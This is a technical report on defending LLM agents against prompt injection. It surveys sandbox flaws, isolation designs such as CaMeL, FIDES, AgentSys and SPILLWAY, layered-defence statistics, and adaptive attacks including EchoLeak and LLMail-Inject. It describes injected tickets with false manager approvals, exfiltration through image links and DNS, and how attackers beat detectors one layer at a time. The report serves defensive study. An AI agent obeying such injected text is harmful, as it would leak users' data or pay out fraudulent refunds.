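An interpreter that only adds up claims shouldn't need a credential. The shop's ordinary code can fetch the spreadsheet and the one order the claim concerns, then copy both into the sandbox. The program in the earlier example could then have stolen only one customer's address, probably the attacker's own.

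### What researchers found in the managed sandboxes

BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, found that AgentCore's Sandbox mode allowed DNS lookups that could carry data out, although AWS had advertised the mode as providing complete isolation. BeyondTrust reported this on 1 September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November but withdrew it, then decided in December to change the documentation instead. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and AWS closed the gap on 15 April, more than seven months after the report.

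AWS still doesn't treat Sandbox mode as private. Its automatic compliance rule, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, fails any custom interpreter in Public or Sandbox mode. VPC mode also needs configuring. In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, Gebala reports that in tests in April, DNS lookups could still leave a VPC that had no DNS firewall. This is one engineer's blog post, but it is consistent with BeyondTrust's advice to include a DNS firewall when moving to VPC mode.

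BeyondTrust also reported that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore could read every S3 bucket in the customer's account and had full access to the account's stored passwords and keys. After a disclosure by Unit 42, AWS added a warning that the default roles are for development and testing. TechRadar reports that Google also updated its documentation after Unit 42 reported a similar finding on Vertex AI. Such a warning helps customers who read it before they deploy, but it doesn't narrow the roles of agents that are already running.

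BeyondTrust also points out that AgentCore accepts the same role for a gateway and a code interpreter. A gateway may need to read stored passwords to call other services for the agent. If a team reuses that role for the interpreter, any code the model writes can also read those passwords, which the interpreter doesn't need.

The same toolkit failed to check who owned a storage bucket, which could let an outsider add code to an agent during the build (AWS, 2026). AWS fixed this in version 0.1.13 and told customers to upgrade. Code added this way would be in the sandbox before the agent read its first ticket, so screening the tickets would not help.

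In none of these cases did code break out of a virtual machine. BeyondTrust even praised AWS for the strength of that boundary. The problems were in the network settings, permissions and build tools around it, all of which a customer can check. A team with a day to spend on its sandboxes would therefore probably gain more from reviewing roles and allowlists than from comparing gVisor with microVMs. (The findings cover AWS and Google. They don't show that Microsoft's sandboxes are better, since researchers may simply have looked at them less.)

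### Misuse of permitted tools

Isolation limits the damage a hijacked agent can do, but it doesn't stop the agent from misusing tools it is allowed to use. If ticket 4127 gets the agent to request a £99 refund, the request follows the route the shop built for refunds, through the gateway to the payment service. The microVM, the proxy and the DNS firewall don't block the request because the agent runs no code and contacts no new address.

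Data can also leave through an approved service. Suppose a shop's agent can look up any order and answer tickets by email. An attacker could inject an instruction to include other customers' addresses in the reply. The email tool looks up the recipient by order number, which prevents the agent from emailing strangers. But here the attacker is the customer on that order, so the email goes to its proper recipient through the approved mail service.

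AWS's list of shared responsibilities reflects this limit. AWS is responsible for isolating the microVM, but leaves input validation and prompt injection prevention to the customer. The microVM is well worth having for an agent that runs code. An agent that only reads tickets, pays refunds and sends email benefits much less, mainly from the separation between sessions, because an attacker can do most of the possible harm through the agent's ordinary tools.

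## Can an agent be designed so that injected text cannot choose its actions?

An attacker can misuse an agent's ordinary tools only if their text affects which tools the agent calls. In the usual agent loop, the text can do this because the model picks each action after reading the result of the last one. Díaz and colleagues point out that every pass through the loop gives an attacker another chance to take over the plan with malicious data. Developers can reduce this influence by having the agent decide what to do before it reads untrusted text, or by limiting what it may do afterwards.

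In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set out the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with negative side effects on the system or its environment. The agent's answers mustn't cause harm later either, for instance through a link that carries private data to the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can reliably meet this standard, so they propose agents that can do less.

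Applied literally, the principle would prevent the shop's agent from doing its job, because the agent reads tickets to pay refunds, and a refund is a consequential action. The designs differ mainly in how much of this kind of work they still allow.

### Six patterns

Each of the six patterns in the paper takes away some of the agent's freedom in return for protection.

| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What injected text can still do |
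|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into an action from a fixed list and never sees the result | Reacting to what it finds | Nothing through results, though a malicious user can choose any action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before any of them runs | Changing course midway | Alter the contents of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and code or another model combines the answers | Using details that don't fit the restricted answer | Falsify the answer for its own document |
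| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and calls tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and stores its answers in variables that the privileged model can't open | Planning around what the text says | Falsify a stored answer |
| Code, then execute | The privileged model writes a complete program that calls tools and quarantined models | Any step the program didn't provide for | Falsify a value in the program |
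| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message once it has served its purpose | Referring back to the user's wording | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to his boss, a fixed plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send the email. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or a third call, but it can change the entire text of the email.

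Map-reduce limits the damage further. If an agent has to collect this month's invoices, a separate model checks each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. Text injected into a malicious file can cause that file to be counted as an invoice, but an attacker could have achieved the same by submitting a fake invoice.

Context minimisation addresses instructions in the user's own message, which plan-then-execute doesn't protect against. The user may have written these instructions, or may be honest and have pasted in malicious text. For example, a customer may ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. The system turns the message into a database query for current offers, deletes the message, and writes its reply from the query's results.

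Beurer-Kellner and colleagues match the patterns to ten kinds of application. A customer service chatbot can use the action selector or context minimisation. For a software engineering agent they list only the Dual LLM pattern, probably because such an agent has to react to so much of what it reads.

The shop could use a form of map-reduce. A quarantined model would read ticket 4127 and return one reason from a fixed list: damaged, lost, wrong item or other. Ordinary code would take the order number from the ticket's record, look up the price, and pay whatever the refund policy allows for that reason. The code would never receive the claim that a manager approved £400, because the model's output has no field for it. The customer could still lie about the damage, and employees would have to handle every ticket marked "other".

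### A program written before the agent reads the email

The developer Simon Willison proposed the two-model design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues developed it into CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL follows the code-then-execute pattern and adds rules about where data may go.

Suppose Ann, a manager, tells her agent to "send the report to the address in Bob's email". The privileged model sees only this sentence. It writes a program along these lines:

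```
email = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address", email)
report = get_file("report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

The quarantined model then reads the email, but it has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and puts the quarantined model's answer into `address` without showing it to the privileged model. According to TechSpot, the programs use a stripped-down version of Python.

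Bob's email may include text written by a stranger, such as a forwarded message. If that text contains an instruction to also send the customer list, the attack fails because no line of the program fetches the list and the quarantined model can't add one.

The stranger's text could instead contain a false notice that the address has changed to the attacker's. The quarantined model may then return that address, and the program will send the report to the attacker while following Ann's plan exactly. Willison writes that he learned of this flaw in his own design from the CaMeL paper.

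CaMeL's interpreter therefore records where each value came from. Before it runs the last line, it can check a data rule that takes into account that `address` came from an email, then block the call or ask Ann to confirm it. The origin alone doesn't distinguish the honest address from the forged one, however, because both come from the same email. A useful rule needs an independent fact, such as a list of the people allowed to read the report. The report goes out if the address belongs to someone on the list; otherwise, Ann has to look at the address and decide.

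The fixed program also has a drawback when nobody is attacking. If Bob writes that he needs last month's report instead, Ann might want the agent to detect this. But the privileged model never receives his email, and the program above has no line for that case.

### Labels for trust and secrecy

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, is less rigid. Its agent still chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, but FIDES hides results that would make the agent's context less trusted. To decide which ones to hide, it attaches labels for trust and secrecy to all data. Ann's might be:

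| Data | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The report | Trusted | Ann, Bob, Carol |
| Bob's email | Untrusted | Ann, Bob |

When the agent combines data, FIDES keeps the stricter label of each kind. A note that draws on the report and on Bob's email is untrusted, because one of its sources is. Its permitted readers are the people who may read both sources:

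{Ann, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Ann, Bob} = {Ann, Bob}

Carol may read the report but not the note.

Ordinary code checks these labels before each tool call, using two rules. A consequential call is allowed only if the decision to make it and all its arguments rest on trusted data. A call that sends information is allowed only if every recipient may read that information. Costa and colleagues also describe a looser rule for messages. The decision to send and the recipient must be trusted, but the text needn't be, so an agent could send a colleague a summary of a web page.

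Ann's request fails even under the looser rule, because the recipient's address comes from an untrusted email. The rule blocks Bob's genuine address as well as the attacker's. If Ann had typed the address herself, the agent could have sent the report.

The main model receives the name of a variable instead of the text of Bob's email. It can open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted, and later calls that require trusted data will fail. It can also query a quarantined model about the variable and restrict the form of the answer. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the user wants a calendar entry if any of the last three emails contains a meeting request. The quarantined model answers yes or no, and the main model receives only that answer. If the answer is yes, another quarantined call extracts the details for the calendar.

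FIDES records each answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source but refuse a sentence. As in Jacob and colleagues' design, an attacker can still cause a false answer but can't pass on an instruction.

The labels track data but not the agent's decisions. If Ann's agent emailed Carol only when a confidential forecast was poor, Carol could learn something about the forecast from receiving the email, whatever it contained. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak. Preventing it would mean forbidding almost every outgoing call after the agent had read a secret.

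### Tasks lost to the labels

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the main and the quarantined model. The table shows the number of successful attacks, excluding cases they considered misjudged. The other columns show the share of tasks completed without an attack, and the average is the simple mean of the four settings.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
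|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES, label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The checks stop the attacks. Hiding text in variables recovers some of the work that the checks would otherwise block, but the agent still completes far fewer tasks than one without any protection. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%, because o1 was better at using the variables. FIDES's average lead over an ordinary agent with the same checks also rose, from 8 percentage points to 16.

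A better model can't recover every lost task, because some tasks require the agent to choose its actions according to what it reads. These make up about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks, compared with 5% in the office workspace. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of these by design, and it would block "Deal with the new tickets" for the same reason.

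The zeros are less impressive than they look because the labels were made to fit the test. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. This measures the method cleanly, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields its attackers will use. If the shop labelled its ticketing system as trusted because it is internal, the injected refund would pass the checks every time.

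### Letting the agent see a little more

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep the protection without fixing the plan in advance. Its premise is that an injection stays in the agent's context after the agent reads it, so it can influence every later step. In undefended AgentDojo runs with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the injection arrived with the first result, 15.4% with the second, 5.9% with the third and 0% with the fourth.

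AgentSys gives each tool result to a temporary worker agent instead of the main one. It works in these steps:

1. Before it calls a tool, the main agent lists the fields it wants back, such as a name and an email address.
2. The worker reads the full result and returns those fields. The system then discards the worker's context.
3. If the worker wants to call another tool that could change something, a validating model decides whether to allow it. The validator sees the user's request and the record of calls, but no tool results.
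4. If the validator refuses, another model deletes instruction-like text from the result, and the worker tries again a limited number of times.

Step 1 resembles Yu and colleagues' ParseData, in which the model also names its fields in advance. The workers add flexibility because they can use several tools to follow a lead without exposing the main agent to the text.

Wen and colleagues compared AgentSys with CaMeL and other defences on AgentDojo, running CaMeL from its published code. They used GPT-4o-mini as the model, and all the attacks followed the benchmark's standard template.

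| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| AgentSys, workers only | 56.1% | 52.6% | 2.2% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed less than half of the ordinary tasks. The makers of a competing defence reported this figure using a small model. CaMeL requires the model to write a correct program in advance, which is harder than choosing one step at a time. FIDES gained a lot from a stronger model, so CaMeL might too.

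The last row, with neither validator nor text deletion, shows that keeping raw results away from the main agent provides most of the protection. AgentSys also completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent, which Wen and colleagues attribute to AgentSys's shorter context. On another benchmark, ASB, 4.25% of attacks succeeded against AgentSys.

AgentSys gives a weaker guarantee than CaMeL, though. The main agent accepts any answer that is a valid object in JSON, a standard format for structured data, so a text field can still hold a sentence written by the attacker. The validator checks only the workers' calls, so it wouldn't review the main agent's decision to send Ann's report. If a worker returned the attacker's address instead of Bob's, the main agent could send the report there.

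### Checking only where an action goes

*SPILLWAY*, a paper by Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), concentrates on this problem. It relies on the fields into which tools already sort their results. An email tool, for example, returns the sender's address in its own field, while an attacker usually writes in free text, such as the body. SPILLWAY's code collects the identities from these typed fields before the model sees the result. When the agent proposes an action, the code checks each destination. A destination passes if the user named it. One that appears only in tool results passes only if the code collected it from a typed field and it does not also appear in free text.

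"Send the report to Bob" passes if the agent got Bob's address from the sender field. "Send the report to the address in Bob's email" initially fails, as it does in FIDES, because that address comes from the body of the email. SPILLWAY can still allow an honest request in two ways. Fixed rules allow some destinations that the user pointed to indirectly, including certain addresses from a source the user told the agent to consult. If no rule applies, a small model must confirm both that the user's task implies this recipient and that the user asked for this action and content.

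The judge can be fooled. In a test with the request "pay the bill", it approved a transfer to the attacker's account. SPILLWAY therefore also removes text that matches fixed patterns for instructions, and never sends the judge a destination found in the removed text. An attacker's address could still get through if no pattern matched the text around it and the judge or one of the rules accepted it.

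Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY on AgentDojo's four settings with GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-Coder 30B and Qwen3 8B. None of the 2,847 standard attacks succeeded, whereas an average of 30.5% succeeded without a defence. Without attacks, agents using SPILLWAY completed 52.2% of tasks on average, slightly below the 54.0% for undefended agents. Under attack, they completed 47.4%, compared with 41.7% for undefended agents, mostly because the removed instructions no longer distracted them.

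One of the removal patterns matches the template used in the standard attacks, which would make any defence look good on this test. But the destination check also stopped every attack on Qwen3 8B without the pattern matching, so the result doesn't depend on that rule alone. Lim and colleagues also replayed attacks from three other projects, which were not aimed at SPILLWAY, and at most 0.6% succeeded on average.

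SPILLWAY preserves more of the agent's work than FIDES, partly because its guarantees are weaker. Its main check covers where an action goes, not whether the action is justified or the amount is right. The shop's refund tool always pays the original card, so the destination in ticket 4127 is legitimate. SPILLWAY might delete the false claim about the manager, but its destination check would not block the £400 refund.

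### Rules and calls that somebody has to pay for

CaMeL, FIDES and SPILLWAY all need someone to describe the tools and the data. For FIDES, Costa and colleagues wrote three general policies, wrapped the tools in code that adds labels, and adjusted the instructions by hand until the model used variables properly. SPILLWAY uses a list of 54 verb prefixes to sort tools by what they do, such as reading or granting access, and a list of 19 argument names that mark a destination. New tools may need new entries in these lists. The shop has only four tools and could write the descriptions in an afternoon, but a company with hundreds would have to keep the descriptions correct as the tools change.

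The descriptions also have to be accurate. FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, and SPILLWAY assumes that a tool's supplier doesn't put an attacker's address in the sender field. Neither assumption holds for a malicious outside tool. In tests by Sakib and colleagues, some models followed most of the instructions hidden in tool descriptions.

The number of extra model calls varies more. A quarantined model adds at least one call for each text it reads, so the shop would pay for 10,000 more calls a day, although it could use a cheaper model for them. AgentSys starts a worker for every tool call by the main agent. SPILLWAY's check is ordinary code, and in tests on harmless tasks with Qwen3 8B it added less than one model call and half a second per task. Three competing defences added between 2.2 and 13.6 calls.

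### False text without a tool call

None of these designs ensures that the text is true. If Ann asks for a summary of her last three emails, an instruction in one of them can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, as Costa and colleagues acknowledge. The plan stays intact and every call is allowed, but Ann doesn't learn what the other two emails said. In the shop, injected text in a ticket could make a morning summary leave out complaints about a dangerous kettle.

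The benchmark results provide little evidence about this risk. By default, FIDES treats an answer to the user as harmless and doesn't check it. With FIDES's label checks on, AgentDojo still counted three successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues reclassified all three as unsuccessful. They reclassified an attack if the check had blocked the call that AgentDojo counted, the policy permitted the action, or the attack changed only text. Lim and colleagues' guarantee likewise doesn't cover misleading content sent to a legitimate recipient, although SPILLWAY does try to remove injected recommendations from answers.

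A stricter policy could allow only trusted text in messages, but the agent could then no longer send anyone a summary of an outsider's email. The shop could reduce the risk with less loss of function by having a separate model summarise each ticket, so that one customer's text can't alter the summary of another customer's ticket. Ordinary code could then count the tickets and link each summary to its original.

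### In the cloud providers' products

Microsoft has gone furthest in turning this research into a product. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. FIDES was still experimental then, and Microsoft's documentation listed it for Python only.

Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. A stranger submits a report with instructions for the agent to read a file of passwords and post its contents as a public comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file, but the context then becomes private, and the comment tool accepts only public data. FIDES blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it. The tool that changes files cannot run at all once the agent has read the stranger's report.

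In the sample code, the comment tool limits secrecy but not trust. If no other check applies, an injection could still make the agent post a false comment that contains no secrets, such as a link to a fake fix. To prevent that, a developer should also set the comment tool to refuse untrusted context.

According to the announcement, FIDES treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, but the documentation gives the default as untrusted and public. Microsoft describes the documented default as failing closed, which is true only of trust. If a developer forgets to label a tool that returns salaries, FIDES will treat the salaries as public and allow them to be sent out. Teams should set both defaults themselves.

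The shop would also have to adapt FIDES to its work. If the refund tool rejected untrusted context, reading a ticket would block every refund in that run, or send all 1,000 a day to an employee. The product treats anything a quarantined model returns as untrusted, even a single word, so the shop would need its own code to check that the word is one of the four permitted reasons and then pass it on as trusted.

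AWS and Google offer components that customers can use to build something similar. AWS's rule that an agent may transfer money only to an account returned by an earlier lookup resembles SPILLWAY's destination check. Google's warranty-claim system separates the agent that reads customers' text from the agents that act, though less strictly than a two-model design would.

FIDES has a mode that tracks labels without blocking anything. The shop could run it on a week of ordinary tickets to count the legitimate refunds the rules would have stopped, and to decide which answers from the quarantined model its code should accept.

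## Do several layers still hold when the attacker adapts?

Suppose the shop puts three layers between its tickets and its refunds, and each misses 10% of injections. If the misses are independent, 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%, of injections get past all three. If the layers all miss the same injections, the second and third add nothing, and 10% get through.

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 63% for 1,000 attempts. If each has a 10% chance, ten attempts give about the same result.

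An attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 1,000 attempts. If they can tell which layer stopped them, and a wording that beats one layer keeps working while they try to beat the next, they need about ten attempts per layer, or 30 altogether. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) cites work by McKenzie and colleagues, who defeated a real safeguard pipeline by breaking its stages one after another.

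### Do layers miss the same attacks?

For two layers that check the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed give an exact formula. If the layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both layers miss exactly the same attacks. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, the formula reduces to 1% + 9% × ρ.

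Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this correlation for layers that check an agent's proposed actions. The test used 1,119 written examples, 560 of which a layer should block. One layer was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the action's text. The others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Expected to get past both, if independent | Measured |
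|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge miss actions almost independently of each other, while a second judge catches only half of what the first one misses. When Yang also counted referrals to a human as misses, the typical correlation was 0.43 between two judges and 0.01 between the rules and a judge. Some of the overlap between judges exists because certain actions are hard for any model to assess, but Yang couldn't determine how much.

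A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added to the stack. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that the original rules and three judges together had missed. A team that buys a better detector could likewise find that its stack catches no more than before.

Nobody in this test tried to get past the layers, but Yang warns that someone familiar with the rules could word a harmful action to avoid them all. Even without such an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in one collection because they weren't written for the areas it covered.

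Alotaibi and Ahmed did test seven safeguards against attackers who adapted, but they used jailbreaks instead of injections, and their model, Vicuna-7B, was small and older. The safeguards didn't fail independently, though much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others. The strongest layer, a classifier, cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. A different attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, beat the same classifier 19% of the time. The classifier's miss rate therefore depended on the attack, whereas multiplying the layers' miss rates together treats each rate as fixed.

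They also compared how many attacks got through the full stack with an estimate based on testing each layer separately. Wherever the data were precise enough to tell, more attacks got through than estimated.

### Twelve defences against determined attackers

The best-known test of this kind comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which appeared in October 2025 and then at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. It used four methods:

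- Gradient descent uses the model's internal calculations to find changes in wording that make the attack more likely to work.
- Reinforcement learning trains a model to write attacks by rewarding it when they succeed.
- Search generates many variants of an attack, keeps the most promising ones and varies those again.
- Human testers write attacks themselves and revise them after each failure.

Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. The table gives results for defences against prompt injection.

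| Defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% success, against 2% for fixed attacks |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detectors | Over 90% success against each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% success |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and looks for the same tool calls | 76% success, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
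| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |

These results are much worse than those from fixed attacks. Wavestone, for example, found that Model Armor blocked at least 95% of automatically generated attack prompts. One successful text in the new study described the attacker's action as a company rule about routine record-keeping, much as ticket 4127 describes a refund as approved by a manager.

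After each attempt against a detector, the attackers' search program received the detector's verdict and confidence score, while the shop's customers see only the reply to their ticket and whether any money arrives. But Model Armor is a commercial product, so an attacker could practise on it from their own account before sending the shop a ticket.

On a selected set of cases, the search program succeeded in 69%, while the human testers as a group succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues write that adding more filters doesn't solve the problem, because their attacks got past combined guardrails too. They still consider detectors useful against attackers who make little effort.

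Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar result a few months earlier in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They adapted their attacks to eight agent defences and bypassed all eight, with a success rate consistently above 50%.

Both studies attacked defences that try to recognise hostile text, alter it or make a model resist it. Neither tested a cap on refunds, permissions tied to one customer, a sandbox or a limit on outside addresses. They also left out information-flow control and CaMeL, although five of Nasr's co-authors had helped to design CaMeL. The results therefore don't show whether those controls would hold. Rewording a ticket doesn't get a £400 refund past a £100 cap. The attacker has to find something the rule permits, such as a £99 refund, or a mistake in the rule.

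### EchoLeak

A mistake of that kind contributed to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from published accounts and calls it the first known prompt injection to extract data from a production AI system.

An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about a confidential matter, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. It followed the instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, without a click, which sent the address and the details in it to the attacker.

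Three layers should have prevented this.

| Layer | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Catch emails that give Copilot instructions | The email read like a request to the person receiving it |
| Link filter | Remove outside links from Copilot's answers | The filter recognised one way of writing a link but not another |
| Content security policy | Stop the browser from loading images from unapproved sites | An approved Microsoft service would fetch an outside address on request |

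The layers worked in different ways and failed for unrelated reasons, as defence in depth usually intends, but the researchers bypassed them one at a time. Two of the three layers were also deterministic, so an attack that got through a gap in one of them would do so every time. The US agency CISA judged that the attack could be automated, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). The third failure resembles the shop's problem with S3, where the rules allowed a trusted service that could also be used to send data to an outsider.

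None of the three layers checked whether a stranger's email should influence an answer drawn from confidential files. Reddy and Gujral write that the attack would fail by design if Copilot never used emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. Information-flow control enforces such rules. This rule would also block some legitimate requests, since employees sometimes want an answer that combines a new supplier's email with their own records.

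Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers didn't have to do anything, and Microsoft said no attacker had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes the kinds of links and images used in the attack from incoming outside content. They didn't reproduce the attack or run experiments, so their table of which defences would have blocked each step is theoretical.

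Microsoft says that when someone reports a way to leak data, it tries to block that class of attack as well as the reported example. This is the right aim but hard to achieve in a product with so many parts. In June 2026 The Next Web reported another chain of three flaws in Copilot, called SearchLeak. The security company Varonis had found that one click on a link could let an attacker steal emails and files. The link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so filters that look for suspicious sites were unlikely to stop it.

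### Single layers and a full stack in LLMail-Inject

Microsoft had by then helped to run a public contest that compared single layers of defence with a full stack. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, in which 839 participants tried to hijack a simulated email assistant. They sent it an email, and a simulated user then asked the assistant for a summary or a fact. An attack succeeded if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences didn't flag it, and the assistant sent the attacker's chosen message to their chosen address.

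The participants knew which defences they faced and how those defences worked. They couldn't see the assistant's answer, but they learned which steps each attempt had completed, so they could tackle the layers separately. Failed attempts carried no penalty, and there were prizes.

The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 attempts. In one of the harder tasks, teams had to make an assistant running on GPT-4o-mini send out a profit forecast from another email. The table shows what share of the teams that tried this task eventually solved it.

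| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker, which looks for signs in a model's internal activity that outside text has changed its task | 44.0% |
| A language model as judge | 31.8% |
| All four together | 16.6% |

The full stack halved the attackers' success rate compared with the best single layer, but one team in six still got through. Multiplying the four separate rates would give 4.4%. The comparison is rough because the rates count teams, not individual emails, and a team that is good at beating one defence is probably good at beating others. Operators face skilled attackers too, so 4.4% would also be too optimistic for them.

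Stacking defences helped partly because a wording subtle enough to pass a detector was often too subtle to direct the model. About 19% of the emails that a defence flagged got the assistant to call the email tool, compared with only 4% of those that escaped detection. The earlier estimate of 30 attempts is therefore too pessimistic for many stacks, because a wording that gets past one layer may stop working once the attacker changes it to get past another.

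Teams that succeeded made an average of 89 attempts before their first success against Prompt Shields, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the judge, though the numbers varied greatly between teams. A program can easily make 506 attempts, but a customer who sent the shop 506 tickets would be easy to notice.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later ran the detectors on 25,323 first-phase emails that had triggered the tool. The judge caught 99.4% of them, and adding Prompt Shields and two versions of TaskTracker raised this to 99.8%. But 7.3% of the emails got past both versions of TaskTracker, compared with the 2.8% expected if their misses were independent. As with Yang's judges, similar layers tended to miss the same attacks.

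For the second phase, in March and April 2025, the organisers strengthened the defences. They updated the detectors, rewrote the judge's instructions, removed special markers from the emails and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. With all the defences on, none of the 90,916 attempts in this phase beat the assistant running on GPT-4o-mini.

This is the strongest result for a stack of mostly probabilistic layers, but it doesn't show which change made the difference, because the organisers made all the changes at once. The second phase was also shorter and drew fewer attempts. The attackers had improved by then. The updated Prompt Shields caught 48.7% of the second phase's attacks, while the older version had caught 60.4% of the first phase's.

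The contest did not restrict who could receive email. Every successful attack had to send a message to an address the user hadn't chosen, so an allowlist of recipients would have stopped them all. Testing an allowlist would have revealed little about detectors, which may be why the organisers left it out.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence on adding a control of this kind. Attackers tried to make a model reveal secrets, and a filter on the model's output, working alone, stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks. Across 5,000 attacks, a stack of defences that all relied on the model still leaked secrets, although its worst leak scored 0.10 for severity, compared with at least 0.9 for each of those defences alone. An output filter suits this task because the operator knows the secrets in advance, but the shop can't list every sentence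 that would be harmful in an email to a customer.

Smaller tests also favour combined layers. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that four layers of defence in a multi-agent system cut the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a content filter reduced simple attacks by 78% but sophisticated ones by only 42%. Both papers tested their own defences, so neither result is a good guide to how a company's stack would do against a skilled attacker.

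### A false approval and a record that contradicts it

Ticket 4127 contains a false claim about authority, and a recent benchmark, *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026), includes many attacks of this type. It tested agents that manage computer networks. The agents read tickets, logs and chat messages, then choose a tool. Some tools are harmless, such as one that fetches a log, and others are risky, such as one that changes the network's configuration.

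Of the benchmark's 130 scenarios, 40 contain no attack, 40 contain an obvious one, and 40 contain a more plausible one, such as a claim that a manager has approved a change or that an emergency requires it. In the remaining ten, a real approval exists and the agent should make the change. These test whether a defence looks safe only because it refuses everything.

The controls worked separately, with three small open models. The first two columns show how often the agent took an unsafe action.

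| Control | Obvious attacks | Plausible attacks | Approved changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Warning in the prompt | 13.4% | 37.8% | 100% |
| Warning repeated after the text | 10.8% | 32.5% | – |
| Spotlighting with delimiters | 8.3% | 28.3% | – |
| Second model call that judges the action without seeing the text | 5.0% | 15.0% | – |
| Ban on configuration changes | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
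| Check against the approval record | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last control is ordinary code. Before a configuration change, it looks up the approval in a separate record, and writing a false approval in a ticket doesn't add one to that record. The code then checks that the tool, device, exact change and time window match the approval. If any of them doesn't match, it substitutes a harmless action such as fetching the logs.

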